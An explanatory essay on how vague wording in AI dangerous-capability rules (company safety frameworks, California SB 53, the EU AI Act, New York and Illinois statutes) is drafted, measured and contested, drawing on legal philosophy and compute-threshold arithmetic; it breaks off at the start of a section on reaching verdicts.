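# Vague definitions of dangerous AI capabilities and their use in disputes over regulation

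## What a dangerous-capability rule says and where its words are unclear

A dangerous-capability rule places duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model once the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause very large harm. The usual example is helping with a biological weapon, and another is a major cyberattack. Since 2023, AI companies, legislatures and standards bodies have all written such rules or begun to write them, mostly to single out a few very capable models. The rules do not depend on whether a model counts as generally intelligent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that dangerous capabilities may arrive before artificial general intelligence, however that is defined, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore tie their safeguards to specific capabilities.

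The level at which a capability counts as dangerous has been hard to define from the start. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued early for government oversight of models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Its first example was a model that allows a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. The 24 authors, who came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, conceded that nobody knew exactly which capabilities were dangerous enough, that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, and that none of the alternatives they had considered seemed fully satisfying.

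### The parts of a rule and the texts that hold it

A complete rule names a capability, sets the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, specifies what evidence will show that a model has reached it, states the duty that then begins, and names who decides. Anthropic's safety framework, its published statement of thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers, has all of these parts. In the wording graded by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one capability was assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The duty was to move to a stricter level of safeguards. Anthropic's own evaluations supplied the evidence, and Anthropic decided what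 they showed.

Some rules use a measurable proxy in place of the capability itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An official can check this count without knowing any biology, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

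Dangerous-capability rules appear in statutes, company safety frameworks and technical standards. A statute is binding because a legislature enacted it. A safety framework starts as a company's promise about its own conduct. Committees of experts and interested parties write technical standards by consensus, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them.

A law can, however, give legal weight to a definition written elsewhere. The California Legislature's SB 53, *Artificial Intelligence Models: Large Developers*, requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described it as the first legislation of its kind in the United States. Because the developer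 must implement its framework, a threshold it drafted for itself acquires legal weight. The framework must also describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards. The developer need not adopt any particular standard, but a standards committee's definition can enter the framework this way and then become part of a legal dispute. Standards have a more direct legal effect in the European Union, where authorities presume that a company complies with a law if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

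So a definition drafted in one place may end up being used in another. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* says that statutory definitions determine both the scope of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. It adds that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their "ordinary meaning", which may differ from how specialists understand them.

### Four kinds of unclarity

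When people call a rule vague they may have any of four complaints in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

Philosophers call a word vague only if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Major cyberattack" clearly covers the shutdown of a national power grid and clearly excludes the defacement of a school's web page. An attack that closes one hospital for two days is a borderline case, and an investigator could know every fact about it and still not know whether to call it major. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, distinguishes vagueness from generality, which is a word's capacity to cover a wide variety of things. "Biological weapon" covers both anthrax and smallpox, but that breadth alone does not make the term unclear.

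An ambiguous text has two or more distinct meanings, and the reader must pick one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives an example from company frameworks, where a threshold for models that can automate attacks on well-defended targets may not specify whether the user is a beginner or an expert. The same model could meet the threshold on one reading and not on the other. Drafters sometimes have reason to leave a text ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a text with several possible meanings attracts votes because each drafter can keep the meaning he or she prefers.

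A threshold can also be exact but lack a method of measurement. Anthropic's framework gave a number for what it would count as a "dramatic acceleration" in the scaling of AI, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company did not indicate how it would measure that acceleration. Without a method, a reader who understands the threshold still cannot tell whether a given model meets it.

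Finally, a legislature may deliberately leave a decision to someone else. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes this practice in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A statute requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and an administrative body then studies the industry and makes regulations that specify what those phrases mean. If the legislature delays penalties until the regulations are made, companies don't have to guess at the meaning in the meantime.

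Different kinds of unclear wording need different fixes. Adding a sentence to the rule can remove an ambiguity, but if a term has borderline cases, the addition usually just moves the borderline. Better science may supply a missing test, but a court can't use it to determine which of two meanings the legislature chose. And anyone who criticizes "fair rate" as too loose without checking whether an agency has since defined it has probably misread the statute.

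### One clause, word by word

Suppose a statute imposed extra duties on the developer of "a model that significantly helps a novice build a biological weapon". The clause is invented, but its wording is close to that used by Anthropic and by Anderljung and colleagues.

"Novice" has borderline cases. A person who left school at sixteen is a novice and a virologist with ten years in the laboratory is not, but a chemistry graduate who has never grown a cell culture could be classed either way. Drafters might define a novice as "a person without a degree in biology", but that would include a gifted biology student one month short of graduation, and it is unclear whether biochemistry or veterinary medicine counts as biology. The word "a" is also ambiguous, because "a novice" could mean the typical novice or the most able one in a thousand.

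A developer and a regulator could in good faith read "helps" in at least two ways. It may refer to the model as customers use it, with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, or to the underlying model without those safeguards. The word also implies a comparison. Specialists use "uplift" for how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it, but "without it" could mean without any AI or with last year's AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that most company frameworks compare a new model with existing technology, including earlier AI systems, and warns that this comparison can make growing danger look like acceptable progress. If each model helps only a little more than the one before, none would count as significantly helping under that comparison, even if the total increase over several models is large.

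"Build" may mean only growing the organism, or also turning it into something an attacker can spread. Anthropic dealt with this ambiguity by mentioning deployment separately. "Biological weapon" is the clearest term in the clause. It is mainly general and only slightly vague, with a plant poison such as ricin as a borderline case. "Model" also seems clear, except when a developer sells one together with search tools and laboratory software.

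The remaining word, "significantly", matters most. It is vague because no exact amount of help marks where significance begins. Even if everyone agreed that it meant doubling a novice's chance of success, the clause would still lack a method for measuring that chance, and no responsible tester can let novices finish the weapon to see how many succeed. Legislators may have chosen the word deliberately so that an agency could define it, as they often do, but they normally name the agency. This clause names nobody, so a reader cannot tell whether the legislators delegated the decision or failed to make it. In practice, the developer will apply the word first.

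### Whether unclear law has any value

Hart argues that no definition, however long, can remove all of this uncertainty. He imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether the rule covers bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates. Every general term, however well it works in ordinary cases, will at some point leave its application undecided, a feature Hart calls open texture. Canons of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting.

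The limits of language are only part of Hart's explanation. Lawmakers also do not know which combinations of facts the future will bring, so they have not fully settled what they want. Hart's example is a child's electric toy car. The people who made the park rule had decided that quiet was worth excluding motor traffic, but they had never weighed quiet against children's play. An official who meets the toy car therefore has no earlier decision to consult and must choose between the two interests. The biological-weapon clause raises the same problem. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described researchers who had given a language model remote control of an automated laboratory. If a novice only makes the request and the model runs the equipment, it is unclear whether the model has helped the novice build a weapon or has built it itself. A drafter who pictured a chatbot giving written instructions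 would not have considered that question.

Hart thought that every legal system has to balance the certainty of rules that people can apply to themselves against the freedom to settle hard issues when they arise, and that the right balance varies with the subject. A flat rule against killing works because few circumstances outweigh a death. "Reasonable care" must stay open because the burden of taking precautions differs from case to case. The invented clause resembles both. Almost nothing outweighs the harm of a biological weapon, but much of the knowledge that would help a novice make one also helps people develop vaccines. A rigid line drawn early would settle that trade-off "in the dark", in Hart's phrase.

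*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) recounts a 1958 exchange between Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart claimed that every rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of doubt, while Fuller went further and insisted that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. On Fuller's view, even a model that met every word of the clause might fall outside it, for example because a government laboratory had commissioned the model to design defences. Hard cases will arise even if only Hart's more modest claim is true.

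Timothy Endicott, another legal philosopher, holds that some of this vagueness is welcome. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), he argued that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law. In a later essay, "The Value of Vagueness", he added that vague rules sometimes regulate conduct better than precise ones and that precise rules are impossible for some conduct. Asgeirsson (2012) reconstructs the reasoning in *Vagueness, Legal Content, and Legal Interpretation*. Words such as "reasonable" depend on several attributes that have no common unit, so for many pairs of cases there is no answer to which is more reasonable. Without such an ordering, nobody can locate a sharp boundary.

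"Significantly helps" is vague in this way. One model might halve the time a novice needs, while another might leave the time unchanged but let one more novice in a hundred succeed. Nothing determines which model helps more. A precise rule would have to pick one attribute and ignore the rest. A vague rule lets courts work out the details where they are competent to do so, and it may encourage caution in people who cannot tell how close they are to the line.

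Asgeirsson accepts much of this but sees less value in vagueness. He argues that the benefits come from a word's many attributes, and that vagueness is an unavoidable consequence of them with no value of its own. He also doubts that judges have the expertise Endicott's argument requires. His examples come from contract and negligence law, but the doubt seems even stronger for virology.

Roy Sorensen rejects the idea that vagueness is useful for delegating decisions in *Vagueness has no function in law* (2001). His argument, as Asgeirsson sets it out, relies on a distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. If two fishermen can't tell by eye whether a fish is big, but a ruler may settle it, the case is borderline only relative to their eyesight. A patch of colour midway between yellow and green is an absolute borderline case, because no instrument will reveal whether it is really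 green. Sorensen argues that handing a decision to someone else is valuable only if that person is better placed to find the answer, and in an absolute borderline case nobody can find it. Since only absolute borderline cases make a word truly vague, true vagueness gives no one a reason to delegate.

Sorensen applies this to the United States Supreme Court's order that schools desegregate "with all deliberate speed". He says the phrase was useful because people close to each school could discover things that the Court could not, so the cases it left open were relative borderline cases. When an absolute borderline case reaches a judge, the judge must announce an answer that he cannot know to be right, and Sorensen considers this insincere.

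Both of his critics reply that he misunderstands the judge's task. Asgeirsson argues that an official facing an absolute borderline case asks whether the thing should count, given the law's purpose, and that it can be better to answer this when the case arises than to guess in advance. Lanius adds that a verdict partly makes law as well as reports it, so a judge who gives honest reasons isn't lying. He also thinks that vague wording saves legislators time they can spend on more important issues.

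The critics have the stronger argument, but Sorensen's distinction is worth keeping. How many more novices succeed with a model's help is a question of fact, at least in principle, and it makes sense to give it to whoever can run the best tests. Whether that increase is "significant" is a policy question even after the tests are done, and technical skill alone does not entitle an agency or company to answer it.

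Words like "reasonable" and "excessive" also raise a practical worry, because a person may apply them differently from an official who reviews the case later. A developer applies "significantly" to its own product with a launch date in view, and may do so long before any official looks. Jeremy Waldron, in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, denies that words like "reasonable" and "excessive" are vague in the philosophers' sense, and suggests that they may guide people with more respect for their intelligence than a rigid rule does. The void-for-vagueness doctrine in American law requires rules to be clear enough to guide behaviour and prevent arbitrary enforcement, but a great deal of unclear wording meets that standard.

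Such wording raises three questions. The first is how the people who must apply it to a real model, from a company's safety staff to a judge, decide what it means. The second is who can exploit its vagueness, whether a developer under commercial pressure or a political majority that had no part in writing it. The third is whether a standards committee, which works by consensus, would settle the meaning better than a legislature, which votes.

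## Choosing how to define the capability

A legislator who finds "significantly helps" too loose can instead use the resulting harm, the compute used in training, a test score, a comparison with the most advanced models, or the developer's size, or let an official name the models. Most laws combine several of these criteria because they have to identify which developers owe a duty and describe the danger that the duty should reduce, and few criteria do both well.

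### The drafter's options

Training compute is the usual measure for deciding which developers a law covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a guide for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that officials can measure and verify compute, and that developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether the law will apply. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can easily fail to serve its purpose. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, and a fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous models each year.

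A definition based on capability does not become outdated as a compute threshold does. A model that can guide a novice to a biological weapon is dangerous however few operations were used to train it. But nobody can measure a capability until the model exists, so a rule based on capability can restrict release but can hardly govern training. It also reintroduces borderline cases over who counts as a "novice" and what counts as "significantly".

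A law could define the capability by a test score, such as a pass mark on a fixed set of virology problems. This seems to offer both a number and a close link to the capability, and it would be quick to apply once the test existed. Building the test is harder, because benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or questions) rarely capture everything a general-purpose model can do. A pass mark is also open to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, since a developer that wants to avoid the duty has a reason to make its model score low.

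A definition can also refer to whatever the most advanced models can do. Such a definition keeps up with the technology without amendment, but a model does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. The stronger reason for singling out the most advanced models is that nobody yet understands them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares this approach with the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have manufactured in the United States. Any substance missing from the list is "new" and needs a licence, whether or not it is poisonous. A similar law for AI would lift the requirements on a model once regulators understood its capabilities and risks well enough. Somebody would still have to decide when they knew enough, and no simple measurement could settle that.

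A developer's size is easy to check from its accounts. A size threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance and puts the duties on firms that can afford testers and lawyers. But size has little to do with danger, since a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a very capable model.

Designation by an official can cover models that no formula covers, because the official can consider the whole model, including who uses it and with what tools. This flexibility creates uncertainty for the developer, which may not know until late whether it owes a duty and may suspect the official of favouring a competitor.

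A definition based on harm needs no proxy, because it refers directly to the deaths and destruction that legislators want to prevent. It can exclude a very capable model that is demonstrably harmless. But risk is even harder to measure than capability, and harm can be observed only after it has happened.

### The words that legislators chose

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The main one was based on capability and required a high level of performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security". Its first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order also specified that a model met this definition even if the developer had added safeguards against dangerous use,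 and even if it merely "could be easily modified" to perform at that level.

Until the Department of Commerce could write detailed technical conditions, the order used a simpler test for its reporting duties, which applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the most capable models of 2024 had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so the general threshold was a little above what any existing model had used.

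California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, started from the same number. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped this provision and required that training also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the Senate version would have covered more models as training methods became more efficient, while the later version would have covered fewer as computing became cheaper.

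The California Legislature's *SB 1047* used numerical thresholds for compute and cost only to determine which models it covered. It defined the developer's duty in terms of harm, with open wording that barred a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

The European Union's AI Act defines the capability by comparison with other models. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The literal wording could mean only the single best model, or all the models near the top. Most developers do not have to choose a reading, because the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point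 operations. A developer above that threshold may still argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk.

A model below 10^25 operations can still fall within the Act. The European Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values learned in training), the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of its users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

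SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets one numerical threshold for models and another for developers. A "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of frontier models whose revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic information about each model and report serious incidents, but they don't need a safety framework. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

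The statute then defines "catastrophic risk" by outcome. It means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
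- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

"Expert-level assistance" could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that even an expert would find useful. A model that teaches standard laboratory methods to a beginner might satisfy the first reading but not the second. The statute is clearer about comparisons with other models. It excludes risks from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form", but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". At least for information, then, a developer cannot excuse a new model's risks by pointing out that an earlier model, such as a competitor's, already provides the same material.

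The statute does not specify how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but amendments merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The enacted text instead requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. California thus set how large a company and a disaster must be, but left developers to decide what level of capability could lead to such a disaster.

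New York first used a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. It set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a frontier model or its output to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March 2026. That version, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word and drops the distillation clause.

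Illinois copied them too, in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the three states' thresholds "materially identical", but one difference could matter during training. California and New York cover a developer that has begun to train a model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the limit. Illinois covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, with no reference to intention, so a developer halfway through a run could argue that it has not yet started to train a frontier model in the legal sense.

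The table separates the words that an official could check with a count or an account book from those that call for judgement.

| Text | Measurable | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data; "at least tens of billions of parameters" | "high levels of performance"; "serious risk"; "substantially lowering"; "easily modified" |
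| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations; training cost above $100 million | "unreasonable risk"; "materially enable"; cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer" |
| EU AI Act (applies to these models since August 2025) | More than 10^25 operations; 10,000 registered business users | "high-impact capabilities"; "most advanced"; capabilities or impact "equivalent" to those of other models |
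| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million; more than 50 people; more than $1 billion | "foreseeable and material risk"; "materially contribute"; "expert-level assistance"; "meaningful" oversight; "substantially similar" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Same figures as California | Same words as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (safety frameworks from January 2028) | Same figures as California | Same words as California, without "intends to use" |

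None of the six texts specifies a benchmark or a pass mark. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion look more exact than they are. An investigator can count the injured after an incident, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to forecast the number. The only criteria that can be measured in advance are compute, parameters, users and money, none of which describes a danger.

### Counting operations near the limit

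Even the compute number leaves room for argument. Engineers commonly estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

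A hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and is trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). The formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10 percent below the American limit. If the law counted only this first stage of training, the developer would have no obligations under the three state statutes.

The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the habits that led to good answers. Suppose the model writes 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. By the same formula, this training adds 9 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, still just under the limit. But writing the attempts also takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds another 3 × 10^24. The total is now 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the limit and makes the model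 a frontier model.

California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. It requires developers to count the operations spent on later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" as well as those of the first stage, and New York and Illinois do the same. A developer could still argue that the model is in ordinary use when it writes attempts, and that only the adjustments are training. The argument is weak, since reinforcement learning cannot happen without attempts, but the statute does not explicitly rule it out. The margin is also only 2 percent, smaller than the formula's likely error, so a developer this close to the limit would need to count operations from its own records.

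Distillation makes a larger difference. Suppose the developer generates 10 trillion tokens of text with this model and uses them to train a smaller model with 100 billion parameters. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text took about 2 × 10^25, for a total of 2.6 × 10^25. Including the larger model's training raises the total to about 1.28 × 10^26.

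Under the American statutes, the answer depends on whether the smaller model is a new model or a "material modification" of "a preceding foundation model". "New" is the more natural reading, because the model has its own parameters and its own training run. It would then fall far below 10^26, even if the count included the compute used to generate the text. In the European Union, Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts the generation of synthetic data towards training compute. This puts the smaller model well above 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. Without the compute used to generate the text, the model would be below that threshold.

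The New York State Senate had included distilled models whose training compute cost more than $5 million, in a clause that New York later dropped. That clause would have covered the smaller model too, since its training would cost about $8.3 million if a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Under the amended law, a second company that obtained the text and trained such a model might have no duties, even if the model were almost as capable as the original.

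A model can fall below a cost limit as computing gets cheaper. At the same assumed prices, the larger model would cost about $142 million to train, enough to meet the $100 million conditions in the final SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. If chips delivered twice as many operations per dollar, the cost would fall to $71 million and the model would no longer meet either condition, although it would be no safer.

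### What precision costs

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American law professor Louis Kaplow offers a way to decide how precise a law should be. He calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if someone settles it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at "excessive" speed is a standard. To choose the number well, lawmakers must first study roads, cars and accidents. Writing "excessive" takes almost no effort, but drivers then have to guess what it means, and a court has to work it out for each case.

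A precise rule therefore takes extra work once, when it is written, while an open standard takes extra work each time it is applied. If the extra work is F for writing the rule and c for each use of the standard, the rule takes less work overall when the number of uses multiplied by c exceeds F. Speed limits easily meet this condition because millions of people drive. For events that are rare or differ greatly from one another, it makes more sense to wait and decide each case as it arises.

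Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise threshold for an AI capability, with tests to support it, would cost $6 million to develop, and that open wording costs an extra $200,000 per model in advice and official time. The precise version pays for itself after 30 models. If developers release ten models a year and the tests become obsolete after two years, it covers only 20 models and saves $4 million, which is less than it cost. Fast technical change therefore counts against precision in Kaplow's calculation, because lawmakers have to pay for it repeatedly.

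Kaplow's argument supports much of the division in the American statutes. Every company that trains large models needs to know whether it has any duties, so the question comes up often, and a compute threshold lets companies answer it at little expense. Far fewer need to know whether a particular model could contribute to a catastrophe, and each case will involve different capabilities and safeguards. A statute can reasonably use a number for the first question and open wording for the second.

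Two features of AI weaken this support. In Kaplow's example, a court decides what counts as "excessive" speed after the driver has acted, which is tolerable because most speeding does not kill anyone. If a developer guesses wrongly about a biological weapon, a court's ruling would come too late to prevent the harm, and the loss could exceed what legislators saved on drafting. Developers will also be the first to apply the open wording of SB 53, so for several years "material risk" may in practice mean what a few companies have decided about their own products.

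### Whether a definition by outcome comes too late

Some campaigners want governments to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Lawyers have objected that a law must apply before the harm occurs, and that a ban defined by extinction could not be applied until it was too late. They want the law to prohibit measurable precursors instead, such as an AI's demonstrated ability to copy itself to other computers or to acquire resources without human help.

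A rule that applies only after harm occurs can help only with later incidents. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, normally within 15 days of discovering the incident. But a law can also refer to a harm and still apply before it happens. A ban on reckless driving refers to injuries that may never happen, and the police can enforce it against a driver who has hit nobody. Similarly, SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and large developers must assess that risk before any of them occur.

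The objection then becomes a lack of evidence. The police know from long experience how often reckless driving ends in a crash. No comparable record exists for AI and mass-casualty weapons, so honest experts can disagree widely about whether a risk is "material", and a developer can usually find one who thinks it isn't. A measurable precursor would give experts less to disagree about, which is a good reason to want one even if a definition by outcome can, in principle, apply before the harm occurs.

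Nuclear arms control is less precise than supporters of numerical limits often suggest when they cite it as a ban on precise quantities and activities instead of on "weapons that might end humanity". The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 prohibits the transfer of nuclear weapons without defining them. The figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use them to plan how closely to watch a country's stocks. They are not amounts that a country may safely divert, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The missile limit, a range of 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms, comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which is an informal agreement among exporting countries, not a treaty.

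These numbers are still useful because an inspector can weigh plutonium, and two governments that distrust each other can agree on the result. They have also lasted, because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and changes only slowly with better design. The amount of compute needed for a given capability, by contrast, falls whenever somebody finds a better way to train a model.

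Export controls on supercomputers are a closer precedent. In the 1990s the United States defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, so raising the limit could not fix the definition, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

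With a precise limit, companies also know exactly where to stop. India and Russia gave their jointly built BrahMos missile a range of 290 kilometres, just inside the export regime's limit, and extended it after India joined the regime in 2016. An AI developer could similarly end a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations or move the remaining work into distillation. Tax codes are full of exact thresholds, and companies plan their affairs around them. Critics of open wording often cite multinational companies that avoid tax by staying just within the law, but that example counts at least as much against precise wording.

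The stronger argument is for using both a numerical threshold, which covers most models with little effort, and an official who can add models that fall below it. The EU AI Act has this structure, and the Commission can also amend the number. The three American statutes have only the number. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and, as Goodwin explains, considers international standards and the views of academics and industry, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and it turned out to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the Commission could designate it even if the developer had rebutted the presumption. The same model would stay outside the California, New York and Illinois statutes until legislators amended them.

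## Deciding whether a particular model has crossed the threshold

California requires large developers to describe their own capability thresholds, so a developer has to decide whether each new model has crossed a threshold that it defined itself. The published wording of most thresholds specifies little about how to make that decision. The developer's staff imagine who might misuse the model and how, choose a test, get the model to perform as well as it can, score the result and compare the score with a cut-off. Experts then judge what the comparison means, and an executive signs the decision.

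### How three companies word their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Its two levels are High, for capabilities that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical, for those that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's statute sets its figures for catastrophic risk at 50 people and $1 billion, so a disaster could meet the state's definition and still be far too small to meet OpenAI's.

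OpenAI also words its thresholds differently for each area. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened, or well-defended, targets when a person gives it only a general goal. OpenAI does not specify how many systems are "many". One of its thresholds for self-improvement requires AI to produce a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, but does not say how large a step must be.

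Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one level for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). CB-1 still depends on whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. In May 2026 the company changed CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, reports that the old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas, but the new level looks harder to reach, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist.

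Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which it links to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". Most of its risk areas have a single level. It calls its levels for misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) "exploratory" and sets no explicit standard of acceptable risk for them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies on how far they had put numbers on their thresholds. The highest score was 25 percent, which the study gives for partial treatment with sparse detail. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic received that score, while G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI received 10 percent and Meta, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere received 0. The companies typically used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without indicating what counts as meaningful. The study graded Anthropic's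 policy of May 2025, so Anthropic's score does not cover the later CB-2 wording.

These grades have little effect on the overall ranking. The criterion carries 45 percent of a group of criteria on risk indicators, which carries 30 percent of a larger group, which carries 65 percent of one of four equally weighted dimensions. It therefore makes up about 2.2 percent of the total (0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25), and a company that went from 25 percent to full marks on numerical thresholds would gain less than two points overall. The individual scores are safer to rely on than the subtotals, some of which don't follow from the study's weights. For example, NVIDIA and Cohere each receive 15 percent for risk indicators as a group, although neither scores above 10 percent on any of the three criteria in it.

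A numerical threshold doesn't help much if the company can withdraw it. According to the same study, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

### From the wording to a verdict

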